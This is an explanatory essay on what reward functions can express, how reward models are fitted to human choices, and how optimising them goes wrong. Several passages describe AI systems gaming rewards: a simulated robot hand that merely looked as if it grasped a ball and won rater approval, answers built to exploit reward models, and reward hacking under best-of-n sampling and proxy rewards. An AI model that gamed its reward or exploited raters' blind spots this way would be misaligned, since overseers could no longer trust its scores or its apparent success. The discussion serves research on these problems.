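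The example adapts one from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Their aim is to take each action in exactly one of two states, and swapping the names of the actions in one state turns this into equal treatment. They show that the aim remains impossible to express even if the actions affect which state comes next. Under a Markov reward, whether an action is optimal in one state cannot depend on which optimal action the agent takes in the other.

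*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a Markov reward can make exactly a given set of policies optimal only if the set consists of every policy that chooses from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test because always going north and always going east are both acceptable, but going north in one place and east in another is not. A Markov reward also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

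Abel and colleagues found such failures in nearly every setting they tried. For each setting, they generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small simulated environments and checked whether each set had a matching reward. The share that did fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. To use it, the developer needs to know which environment the agent will face, because a task that has a suitable reward in each of two environments may have none that works in both.

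RLHF usually scores one answer to one question, so the score cannot favour equal treatment as such, though it can favour long answers for everyone. A rater who sees one conversation at a time cannot judge equal treatment either.

### Adding memory

Recording whether the assistant's first answer was brief or long solves the council's problem. The state then consists of the language of the current question and the record, which starts blank. The assistant earns 1 for each later answer whose length matches the record and 0 for any other answer. Both acceptable policies now earn the maximum, while a policy that treats the languages differently loses reward once it has answered questions in both.

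The reward is still Markov, but over six states instead of two. The increase is small because the council knew exactly what the assistant had to remember. A developer who doesn't know this may have to keep the whole history. With two languages and two lengths, there are four options at each step, so there are over a million possible histories of ten steps and over a trillion of twenty. Hardly any of them will occur in training. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning.

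A reward model that reads a whole conversation has some memory, but equal treatment requires memory across different people's conversations. The council would have to decide whether the assistant should have access to other people's conversations.

### Options that people do not rank

Memory does not help when people have no ranking to express. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang imagines someone who tastes a sharp, cold lemon sorbet and a sweet, warm slice of apple pie and finds neither better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still tastes no better to them than the sorbet, so the two were not equally good.

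No utility function can represent these judgments. If neither dessert is better, the sorbet and the plain pie must have the same number. Adding cream then raises the pie's number above the sorbet's, but this person doesn't prefer the pie with cream to the sorbet. Making the numbers more precise doesn't help. The objection that a little cream is too small an improvement to notice also fails, because Chang allows as much cream and cinnamon as it takes to make the pie clearly better than it was.

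Philosophers disagree about how to explain this. Some think that one dessert really is better and the person doesn't know which. Chang replies that people have authority over what tastes better to them at the moment, although a critic could answer that we sometimes misjudge even our own enjoyment. Another explanation is that the two pleasures have no common unit, but this can't be a complete explanation, because people easily rank things without one. For example, a lifetime's achievement contributes more to someone's well-being than a slice of pie. Chang's own view is that the desserts are "on a par", a fourth relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Things on a par are comparable, so a choice between them can still be rational.

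Developers would have to respond differently to these explanations. If the person is merely ignorant, a utility function exists, and developers should treat it as uncertain and gather more evidence. If the desserts are on a par, no amount of evidence will let developers place both on a single scale. Oxford Law Faculty's *The Parity Model* applies Chang's view to AI and argues that most systems are wrongly built on the assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. One of its examples is a choice between two job candidates with different qualifications.

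One could reply that an agent has to choose anyway. The person will eat the sorbet, the pie, both or neither, and a policy has to specify some action in every state. If the person's preferences have a gap, the agent's choice will fill it, so assigning a number to each option seems to do no harm.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can lead it to make bad trades. Suppose an agent accepts any swap unless it prefers what it already has. It starts with the pie with cream, swaps it for the sorbet, and then swaps the sorbet for the plain pie, which is worse than the pie it started with. An agent with a utility function would never do this, but an agent with gaps can also avoid it by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse. So an agent with incomplete preferences needs memory, but it doesn't have to rank everything.

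The reply also leaves out how the scores are used. If the plain pie and the sorbet both score 5, adding a little cream to the pie is enough to make a reward-maximising agent choose it every time. An overseer who sees two equal scores also cannot tell whether people regard the options as interchangeable or find the choice so hard that they would want to make it themselves.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, distinguishes picking an option arbitrarily from resolving a hard choice by deliberation. Picking is fine when choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but it seems wrong for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. In Wang's view, current AI agents can pick but cannot resolve such a choice, because they cannot revise their own objectives as a person does when deliberating. We may not want agents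 to have that ability, but they may still need to recognise hard choices so that they can pass them to a person.

A partial order can represent a gap in someone's preferences because it ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. It can be built from several utility functions by ranking one option above another only when every function gives it a higher value. Suppose one function gives the sorbet 5, the pie 3 and the pie with cream 4, while another gives them 3, 5 and 6. Both functions rank the pie with cream above the plain pie, but the first ranks the sorbet above both pies and the second ranks it below both. The sorbet is therefore left unranked against either pie, which fits all three judgments. The partial order does not show whether the unranked desserts are on a par or incomparable, and the agent still needs a rule for choosing between them.

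### Refusing to trade one thing for another

People sometimes insist that no benefit could justify a particular risk. A single number per step cannot represent this, however large the penalty. Suppose a disaster scores −1,000,000, a useful service 10 and doing nothing 0. An agent that maximises expected utility will provide the service whenever the risk of disaster is below about 1 in 100,000. Raising the penalty to −1,000,000,000 lowers the threshold to about 1 in 100 million, but the agent will still accept any risk below that.

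The axiom responsible is continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) replaces it for disasters with an axiom called Safety First, under which any lottery with even a tiny chance of disaster is worse than every lottery without one. If providing the service is better than doing nothing, continuity requires some mixture of the service and disaster to be exactly as good as doing nothing. Under Safety First, no mixture can be, because any chance of disaster makes it worse than doing nothing, and without that chance it is just the service, which is better.

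They build on a theorem that the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954. If a preference obeys the other three axioms but not continuity, it can be represented by giving each option a list of numbers and comparing the lists lexicographically, like words in a dictionary. The agent compares the first numbers and looks at the next ones only if there is a tie. Under Safety First, two numbers are enough. A safe outcome gets (0, its ordinary utility) and a disaster gets (−1, 0), so the expected value of the first number is minus the probability of disaster.

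With the added assumption that past events don't change the ranking of what follows, the pair obeys an equation much like the earlier one. For an event e that is not a disaster and does not end the run, followed by a sequence τ,

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ))

The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so the reward for e is weighted by that probability. In a four-step example, the agent gives up a large reward on one side to take the safer route on the other. From a state where both routes are equally risky, it takes the route to the reward.

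But exact ties are rare outside such examples. Almost everything an assistant does has some tiny chance of contributing to harm, and an agent that put safety strictly first would give up any amount of usefulness to reduce that chance by a billionth. Most people will cross a road to buy a sandwich, so their preferences allow trading some safety for convenience. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic rewards suit only cases where such trades are unacceptable, and that these cases may be uncommon.

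A less extreme form is a constraint, where the agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another quantity within a limit. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) gives the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a limit. Suppose a day of foraging yields 10 units of food with a 2% risk, staying in the burrow yields nothing with no risk, and the limit is 1%. The best policy is to toss a coin each morning and forage on heads, which gives 5 units on average at exactly 1% risk. No single reward can make the coin toss strictly best, because the expected reward of the toss is halfway between those of foraging and staying.

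This goal violates independence. Foraging every day breaks the budget, so staying is better. But if each option is mixed half and half with staying, the preference reverses, because foraging mixed with staying yields 5 units of food within the budget, while staying mixed with staying still yields none. The goal also violates continuity, because foraging on a coin toss is better than staying, but any higher chance of foraging breaks the budget and is worse than staying.

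Hamidi and Deacon use such limits to argue that scalar rewards cannot describe the goals of living things. Their example is strong for animals that treat risk as a budget. They also argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank against each other. This argument is less convincing because completeness concerns the preferences of one agent, and evolution is not choosing between grass and grasshoppers.

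### Comparing the forms

Developers can also give each step several numbers and keep them separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) starts from the same two-state problem that no single Markov reward can solve. For the council, two numbers are enough. If there are as many questions in English as in Welsh, the first number can be +1 for a long answer in English and −1 for a long answer in Welsh, with the signs reversed for the second number. The council then accepts any policy if neither average is negative. Both equal policies average 0 on each number, and each unequal policy has a negative average on one of them.

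Without a rule of that kind, a vector of numbers is mostly useful for eliminating bad options. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers and recorded deaths, regional fairness and travel distance for each. They discarded every policy that another beat on some measures and matched on the rest, and left policy-makers to choose among the others. But the choice between the remaining options can still be easy. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are each better in some respect, so neither is eliminated, although nobody would hesitate between them.

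The table compares the six forms on the examples above. The scalar, vector and lexicographic forms are Markov, with no added memory.

| Form | Equal treatment in either language | Sorbet and pie unranked | Safety before everything else | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | No | No | No, some risk is always worth taking | Must satisfy all five axioms |
| History-based scalar | Yes | No | No | The number of histories grows very fast |
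| Vector | Yes, with a minimum for each number | Yes, but many easy choices stay unranked too | Only if safety has priority | Someone must add a rule for choosing |
| Lexicographic | No | No | Yes | Lower priorities matter only in exact ties |
| Constrained | Yes, with limits on unequal treatment | No | Only if the limit is zero and a policy can meet it | The best policy may have to be random |
| Partial order over policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | May not identify a best policy |

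The lexicographic form fails on equal treatment for the same reason as the scalar one. The pairs of numbers for the acceptable policies have the same total as the pairs for the unacceptable ones. If both acceptable pairs ranked above both unacceptable pairs in dictionary order, their total would have to rank higher too.

The partial order can express everything in the table largely because it is little more than a list of what the developer wants. The scalar reward is popular because algorithms can work backwards from the value of later states to the best action now, which makes planning and learning much easier. When the task is to fetch a parcel by the quickest route, the five axioms exclude nothing that matters, so a scalar is the sensible choice. But a scalar cannot express the aim of dividing an assistant's attention fairly between groups of people.

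### What the numbers mean

A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax (the form of the words) but have the same semantics (what they describe). They treat rewards, and the rules for adding them up, as the syntax of a goal. The goal's semantics is the preference over policies that those rewards represent, so two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same order.

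If a utility function u represents someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, just as the warmer of two rooms has the higher temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 10 would turn a rise of 1.3 into a rise of 13 without making any answer better. For the same reason, if one reward model gives an answer 5 and another gives a different answer 8, the scores don't show which answer people would prefer.

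Rewards for individual steps can be altered in fewer ways than utilities for whole outcomes without changing the goal. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the goal, but adding the same amount to each step can change it. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel in two steps for a total reward of 5 or in four steps for a total of 4. If a developer adds 1 to every step, the totals become 7 and 8, and the robot takes the slower route. Bowling and colleagues find that the preference determines the reward function only up to multiplication by a positive number.

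In reward shaping, developers give an agent extra rewards for progress so that it can start learning before it finishes a task. Abel and Ho use the example of someone training to run a marathon in under four hours who also sets out to beat the previous day's time. Suppose runners earn a point for each minute they take off the previous day's time. A runner who goes from 260 minutes to 250, back to 260 and then to 250 again earns 20 points, whereas one who reaches 250 and stays there earns 10. Runners therefore score most by repeatedly slowing down and then improving. Taking away a point for each minute lost removes this incentive, and both runners then earn 10.

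The computer scientist Andrew Ng and colleagues proved the general result in 1999. Developers can choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. In the running example, the potential is minus the runner's time. Over a long run, each state's potential enters the sum once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure, and the discounts match so that the two cancel. With γ below 1 and potentials that stay within fixed bounds, all that remains in an endless run is −Φ(starting state). This is the same for every policy, so the extra rewards cannot change which policy is best.

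Shaping can change nearly every number in a reward function without changing the goal, but adding even a small bonus for each step can change it. Comparing two reward functions number by number is therefore a poor way to tell whether they define the same goal. An agent may also learn much faster from one reward function than from another with the same goal, so developers have a reason to change the numbers even when they are happy with the goal.

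## Fitting the function to human choices

Raters can usually say which of two answers is better, but hardly anyone can give an answer a precise score, such as 1.31. Developers therefore collect choices and infer scores that would explain them. This requires a theory of how people choose, so the scores depend on that theory as well as on the choices.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a theory that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, each answer has a positive strength and wins comparisons in proportion to it, so an answer of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times out of four. The score r is the logarithm of the strength. The probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B then depends only on the difference between their scores:

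P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%.

Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Suppose ten raters compare the same two answers and seven pick A. The loss is the sum, over all ten choices, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave each choice. If A's score minus the other answer's is 0, the loss is 6.93, and if the gap is 2, the loss is 7.27. The loss is lowest, at 6.11, when the gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, because the model then gives A a 70% chance of being picked, which matches the share of raters who picked it.

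In practice, many pairs are judged by only one rater, and a network has to learn from all the pairs together. After each comparison, the training algorithm raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other. The adjustment is larger when the model gave the choice a lower probability, with a weight of 0.9 if that probability was 10% but only 0.1 if it was 90%. Because the same parameters produce every score, a comparison of two answers about sleep also shifts the scores of answers about caffeine, and the network can score answers that nobody has compared.

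The gap between two scores measures how consistently raters choose, which may be very different from how much they care. Suppose 95% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, but only 70% prefer an answer that warns about a dangerous mix of medicines, because the rest don't know about the danger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps are 2.94 and 0.85. Training maximises the average score, so avoiding the spelling mistake counts more than three times as much as giving the warning. The model is reasonable when people make more mistakes between options that are close in value, but it works badly when they spot small faults easily and miss large ones.

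Developers can also ask raters how much better one answer is than the other. Lambert reports that developers usually discard this information and keep only which answer raters preferred. For Llama 2, Meta used it to require a larger gap between the two answers' rewards when raters saw a larger difference, but stopped doing so for Llama 3 because the improvement had become small.

### When raters disagree

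The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score, as if all the raters were one slightly inconsistent person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when raters have different preferences. In their main example, a chatbot advises American school students on applying to university, and most of its users come from wealthier families. The question is whether it should mention the Pell Grant, which helps students on low incomes.

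Suppose answer A leaves out the grant and answer B explains it. Sixty wealthier students prefer A by 1 unit, because B wastes a little of their time. Forty poorer students prefer B by 5 units, because they may not be able to afford university otherwise. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap is

ln(60/40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 in favour of A

The average difference in utility is

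(60 × 1 − 40 × 5) / 100 = −1.4, or 1.4 in favour of B

The fit cannot detect this. If the forty students preferred B by only 0.1, they would make the same choices, but the average utility would favour A by 0.56. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, however many comparisons it has.

Inconsistent choices help the fit reflect strength of preference a little. If each student chose with the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the sixty would sometimes pick B, while the forty would hardly ever pick A. A would then win only 44% of the time, and the fitted gap would be 0.24 in favour of B. But the forty, who prefer B by 5 units, would already pick it more than 99% of the time. Raising their preference to 50 units would increase the fitted gap only from 0.24 to 0.25, although the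 average difference in utility would rise from 1.4 to 19.4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks three or more answers by their Borda count, assuming unlimited comparisons between random pairs and a small penalty on large scores. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The name comes from an election method in which candidates earn a point for each rival that a voter ranks below them.

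Under the Borda count, the ranking of two answers depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose developers add answer C, a confused explanation of the grant. The sixty students rank the answers A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of comparisons that each answer wins against the other two.

| Answer | Everyone ranks honestly | The sixty pretend to prefer C to B |
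|---|---|---|
| A: no mention of the grant | 60% | 60% |
| B: clear explanation | 70% | 40% |
| C: confused explanation | 20% | 50% |

B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and C is nobody's favourite. The sixty can put A back in first place by pretending to prefer the confused explanation to the clear one. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but some users may have a reason if a company learns from their feedback.

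Average utility may not be the right target either. It requires a common unit for different people's preferences, which choices alone don't supply, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the ranking matches average utility when the differences between raters affect every answer in the same random way. The two are most likely to differ when one group has much more at stake than another.

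Raters can also disagree because they were given different instructions. Anthropic published a set of comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful answer for some pairs and the less harmful answer for others. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted models to each part and to both together, without giving the models the instruction used for each pair. They then tested how often each model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots.

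| Fitted to | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious version | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and uses a score near the bottom of the range. An answer that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other has a wide range, so it gets a low score. This nearly halves the preference for harmful answers and reduces helpfulness by two percentage points. But treating every disagreement this way would also lower the score of an answer such as B, which most users find slightly annoying and some badly need.

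### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to behaviour in general and infers a person's reward function from what they do. It could be useful when people can show what they want more easily than describe it, as in driving.

Fitting a reward function to choices is difficult because behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the second part a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. Here are three explanations for why someone bets every Friday.

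| Explanation | Reward for betting | Reward for not betting | How they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Bets on Fridays, whatever the reward |

All three explanations predict the same bets. An assistant that accepted the first would help the person bet, while one that accepted the second would try to stop them. Watching the person for longer or in new situations doesn't help to tell the explanations apart, because each can be extended to fit whatever the person does. If the observer knew the person was rational, though, watching them in varied situations would narrow down the reward function.

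Scientists often deal with this problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning the rational explanation into the anti-rational one takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. The indifferent explanation is close to the shortest possible, because it contains the policy and hardly anything else. A realistic account of a person needs much more detail. It would have to cover, for example, an experiment in which people offered more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and in which the effect was stronger for some goods than for others. Simplicity therefore tends to favour the wrong explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about minus signs, given a reasonable programming language, but they argue without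 proof that the realistic account is complex.

No sensible person believes the anti-rational explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often reach the same verdict. They conclude that people share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them.

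One such assumption is noisy rationality, which says that people choose better options more often than worse ones. It rules out the anti-rational and indifferent explanations, and the Bradley–Terry model is a version of it. If developers reversed the sign of every score and assumed that raters tend to pick the worse answer, the model would fit the recorded choices equally well. Noisy rationality fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who bets on nine Fridays out of ten while trying to stop appears to value betting more than not betting, by ln 9 (about 2.2), and each further lapse counts as more evidence that they prefer to bet.

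Developers can instead assume a particular bias. Suppose betting brings 4 units of excitement at once and 6 units of loss later, and the person gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. On Friday, betting is worth 4 − 3 = 1, so they bet. On Monday, both the excitement and the loss are in the future, so betting on Friday is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and they ask an assistant to block the betting site. With this bias, both choices fit a single reward function in which betting is a net loss of 2.

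This explains the requests better than treating one of them as a random slip. But the person may really value different things on Monday and on Friday, and giving the present more weight may not be a mistake. The requests fit both accounts, so someone has to choose between them. Developers could ask the person, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's views of their own values change with the order of the questions, so developers would still have to decide which answers to trust. By default, they make the choice when they pick the formula, often without presenting it as a decision about what people want.

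### What raters notice and believe

A rater can have clear preferences, choose consistently and still give misleading feedback if they misunderstand what they are judging. In a case from 2017, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked as if it was holding the ball, and the raters approved.

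Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether a piece of code works and whether it has a security flaw. The behaviour's true value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the rater cares about that feature. The rater's feedback is the same sum, but over the features the rater believes the behaviour has.

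Suppose a rater values working code at 2 and a security flaw at −5. They give a working program 2 because they haven't noticed its flaw. A model that assumes they saw the flaw learns that flawed code can deserve 2. If the rater misses every flaw in the data, they would give the same scores whether they valued a flaw at −5, 0 or +5, so the fitted function may even reward flaws.

Suppose the rater also sees a working program whose flaw they do notice, and rates it 2 − 5 = −3. If developers know what the rater believed about each program, they can subtract the first rating from the second and find that a flaw is worth −5. They can then correct the first program's value from 2 to −3, although the rater never changed their rating. This one example can also correct the values of many other programs whose flaws the rater missed.

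The proposal directly addresses the problem that a reward model's score mixes what raters care about with what they believe. So far it is theoretical, and Lang and Forré report no experiments. Developers also usually won't have a full list of the features a rater cares about, or a record of what the rater believed. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of the rater's beliefs can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can and the feedback leaves no ambiguity. They suggest using large AI models to build the broader model. But if the AI model also misses the flaw, the correction will fail for the same reason as the original feedback.

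### A value or something that goes with it

Raters' choices may not reveal why they preferred an answer, even when the raters are well informed. If the more honest answer in every pair is also the more formal one, a score for honesty and a score for formality fit the choices equally well. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which of two such explanations language models adopt.

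They combined 11 values, such as justice, loyalty to commitments and avoiding harm, with 20 pairs of superficial preferences, such as formal or informal address. Each test began with 5, 20 or 40 examples of one user's choices. In every example, the user chose an option with one value and one superficial feature over an option with a different value and the opposite feature. For example, the user might always choose a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that corrects past errors. The test question swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether this user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that corrects past errors.

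Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta gave 104,725 usable answers. They predicted the choice that matched the user's value only 30% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Rates for individual models ranged from 23% to 40%. Giving the models forty examples worked no better than giving them five. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the average to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

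The examples support both explanations equally, so this result shouldn't be read as a 70% error rate. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. They also did not give people the same task. In one check, people predicted the intended choice 91% of the time, but they had been told which value the user preferred. The ambiguity of the examples is a weaker explanation for the models' low score after explicit instructions. The models did well when told which values the options expressed, so they probably had trouble working out the value from the examples.

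The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, which are well behind the best current ones, and these models learned from examples in a prompt. A reward model learns by changing its parameters, so it may behave differently. But no fitting method can separate two features that always occur together in the data. Developers have to collect comparisons that separate them, such as one between a formal, dishonest answer and an informal, honest one.

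### Similar training, different scores

If several scores fit the choices, models with similar training may learn different ones. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared ten publicly available reward models, nine of them among the top twenty on RewardBench, a standard test for such models. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Tokens are the words, parts of words and symbols from which language models build text, and each vocabulary had about 128,000 to 256,000 of them.

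Two models from the same developer gave very different results. One ranked "wonder", "hope" and versions of "love" near the top, while the other ranked "freedom" first and also favoured "opportunity" and "discovery". The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to violent words and slurs, and the second mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, perhaps because those words often appear in answers that raters reject as harmful.

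To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where over 12,000 visitors made 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two reward models had an average τ of 0.55, which means they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. A reward model and the human ranking had an average τ of 0.29, or about 65% of pairs.

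The lower figure is weak evidence that the models misrepresent people. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a different question, "Which do you rank higher?" They ranked the universe first, which may have little to do with what they want from a chatbot. The disagreement between the models is more informative because the question was the same for all of them. Still, developers fit reward models to whole answers, and the models might agree more on those than on single words or short phrases.

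These ten models differed in their data and methods, and in the language models they were built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They found that reward models built from Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built from Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference remained when they trained their own reward models with identical choices and settings, and it persisted as they varied the source and amount of data. Llama and Gemma already differed in this way in the probabilities they assigned to these words before any training on preferences.

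The starting model supplies some of the assumptions that the raters' choices leave open. A developer who picks Llama over Gemma for its speed or licence also gets a slightly different view of what is good, though no rater expressed a preference for either view.

### What a good fit shows

Developers usually test a reward model on choices that they kept out of its training data. If it predicts them well, its scores meet Carnap's similarity requirement for comparisons of that kind, because the higher score can replace a rater's choice in most of them. This evidence is particularly useful when the model will only rank answers much like the ones in the test.

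If raters split 60 to 40 over the Pell Grant, no single score can agree with more than 60% of their choices on that pair. A model that reaches 60% fits as well as any single score can, but it is still wrong about every student who needs the grant. Developers therefore need to know how often raters agree with each other to judge whether 60% or 70% is good.

A more serious problem is that the function is meant to capture what people want, but the test compares its scores with what raters picked. If raters overlook security flaws in the training data, they will probably overlook them in the test too, and a model that has learned to ignore flaws will get full marks. Giving some of the test pairs to security experts with plenty of time would reveal the error, but adding more ordinary raters would not.

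Temperature is a good replacement for "warmer" despite its exceptions, and we know when a thermometer reading is likely to differ from how warm something feels. With a reward model, developers have to look for the exceptions by testing pairs of answers in which features that usually occur together, such as length and quality, do not. If a model matches raters' choices on 75% of ordinary pairs but only 40% of pairs in which the shorter answer is better, it is probably scoring length as well as quality.

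## Training on the function: why agreement in most cases is not enough

Carnap asked only that people be able to use the explicatum (the precise concept) in most cases where they had used the explicandum (the vague one). This is a sensible standard for a concept that people use to describe things. In some rooms, a thermometer reading doesn't match how warm a person feels, but nobody picks rooms for that reason, so the exceptions stay rare. Developers, however, use a reward model's scores to decide which answers a language model will give. Training favours answers with high scores, including overrated ones, so the exceptions become more common the harder developers optimise.

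### Taking the best of many answers

The simplest way to optimise against a score is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the score agrees with the developer's aim on 99% of answers but ranks the other 1%, which are flawed, above all the rest. The chosen answer is then flawed if any of the n samples is flawed, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

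To see what happens to quality, suppose also that the true quality of sound answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the score ranks these answers correctly, and that flawed answers have a true quality of 0.

| n | Chance that the chosen answer is flawed | Average true quality | Chance that it outscores a fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 | 91% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 | 99% |
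| 1,000 | above 99.9% | below 0.001 | 99.9% |

Quality rises at first, because choosing among sound answers helps, and then collapses, while the last column, n/(n + 1), keeps improving. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) makes the same point about best-of-n sampling in general, that a high win rate according to the score can accompany a growing loss of true quality.

If a share p of answers is flawed in this way, quality peaks at about 1/√p samples. Cutting the flawed answers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 therefore moves the peak only from about 10 samples to about 100.

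An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem. About 2% of random pairs contain one sound and one flawed answer, so the score would agree with careful raters on about 98% of pairs, an excellent result for a reward model. The outcome depends on where the score ranks the flawed answers. If it ranked them at random among the sound ones, the highest-scoring of n answers would be flawed 1% of the time, whatever the value of n.

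The example assumes the worst case, but the errors of real reward models are not random either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one sound and one designed to exploit the score. On average, the models scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, depending on the model. When the exploit removed an answer's hedges, one model scored the sound answer higher in only 21% of pairs.

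### When one reward can rise while another falls

Reward hacking usually means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is impossible. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

In their example, a robot cleans a house. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1 each to the owner, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. The robot then prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse, so the two reward functions are hackable. If the robot's reward counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, the robot may be indifferent where the owner isn't, but it never prefers a set of rooms that the owner thinks is worse.

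This changes if the robot can choose at random. It could then either clean only the attic or randomise, with a 40% chance of cleaning all three rooms and a 60% chance of cleaning none.

| Policy | Robot's reward (attic and bedroom) | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Lottery | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

The robot prefers the attic and the owner prefers the lottery. The same method produces reversals like this in a very wide range of cases. It mixes a policy that is best on both rewards with one that is worst on both, in varying proportions. For any other policy, one mixture scores the same on the first reward and one scores the same on the second. Here, the attic-only policy matches a one-third chance of cleaning everything on the owner's values and a one-half chance on the robot's reward. Any mixture between those two scores higher than the policy on one reward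 and lower on the other. The rewards avoid a reversal only if the two matching mixtures are the same for every policy, and then the rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues prove the general result for Markov rewards in settings with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can use any randomised policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The same holds if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy. If the set of policies is finite, though, every reward is unhackable with respect to at least one other reward that ranks the policies differently and doesn't give them all the same value.

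So a developer cannot make a simplified reward safe against every kind of optimisation. This result is weaker than it sounds, because two rewards count as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny and training would never come near either policy. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability also doesn't show whether the policy that training produces is beneficial or harmful.

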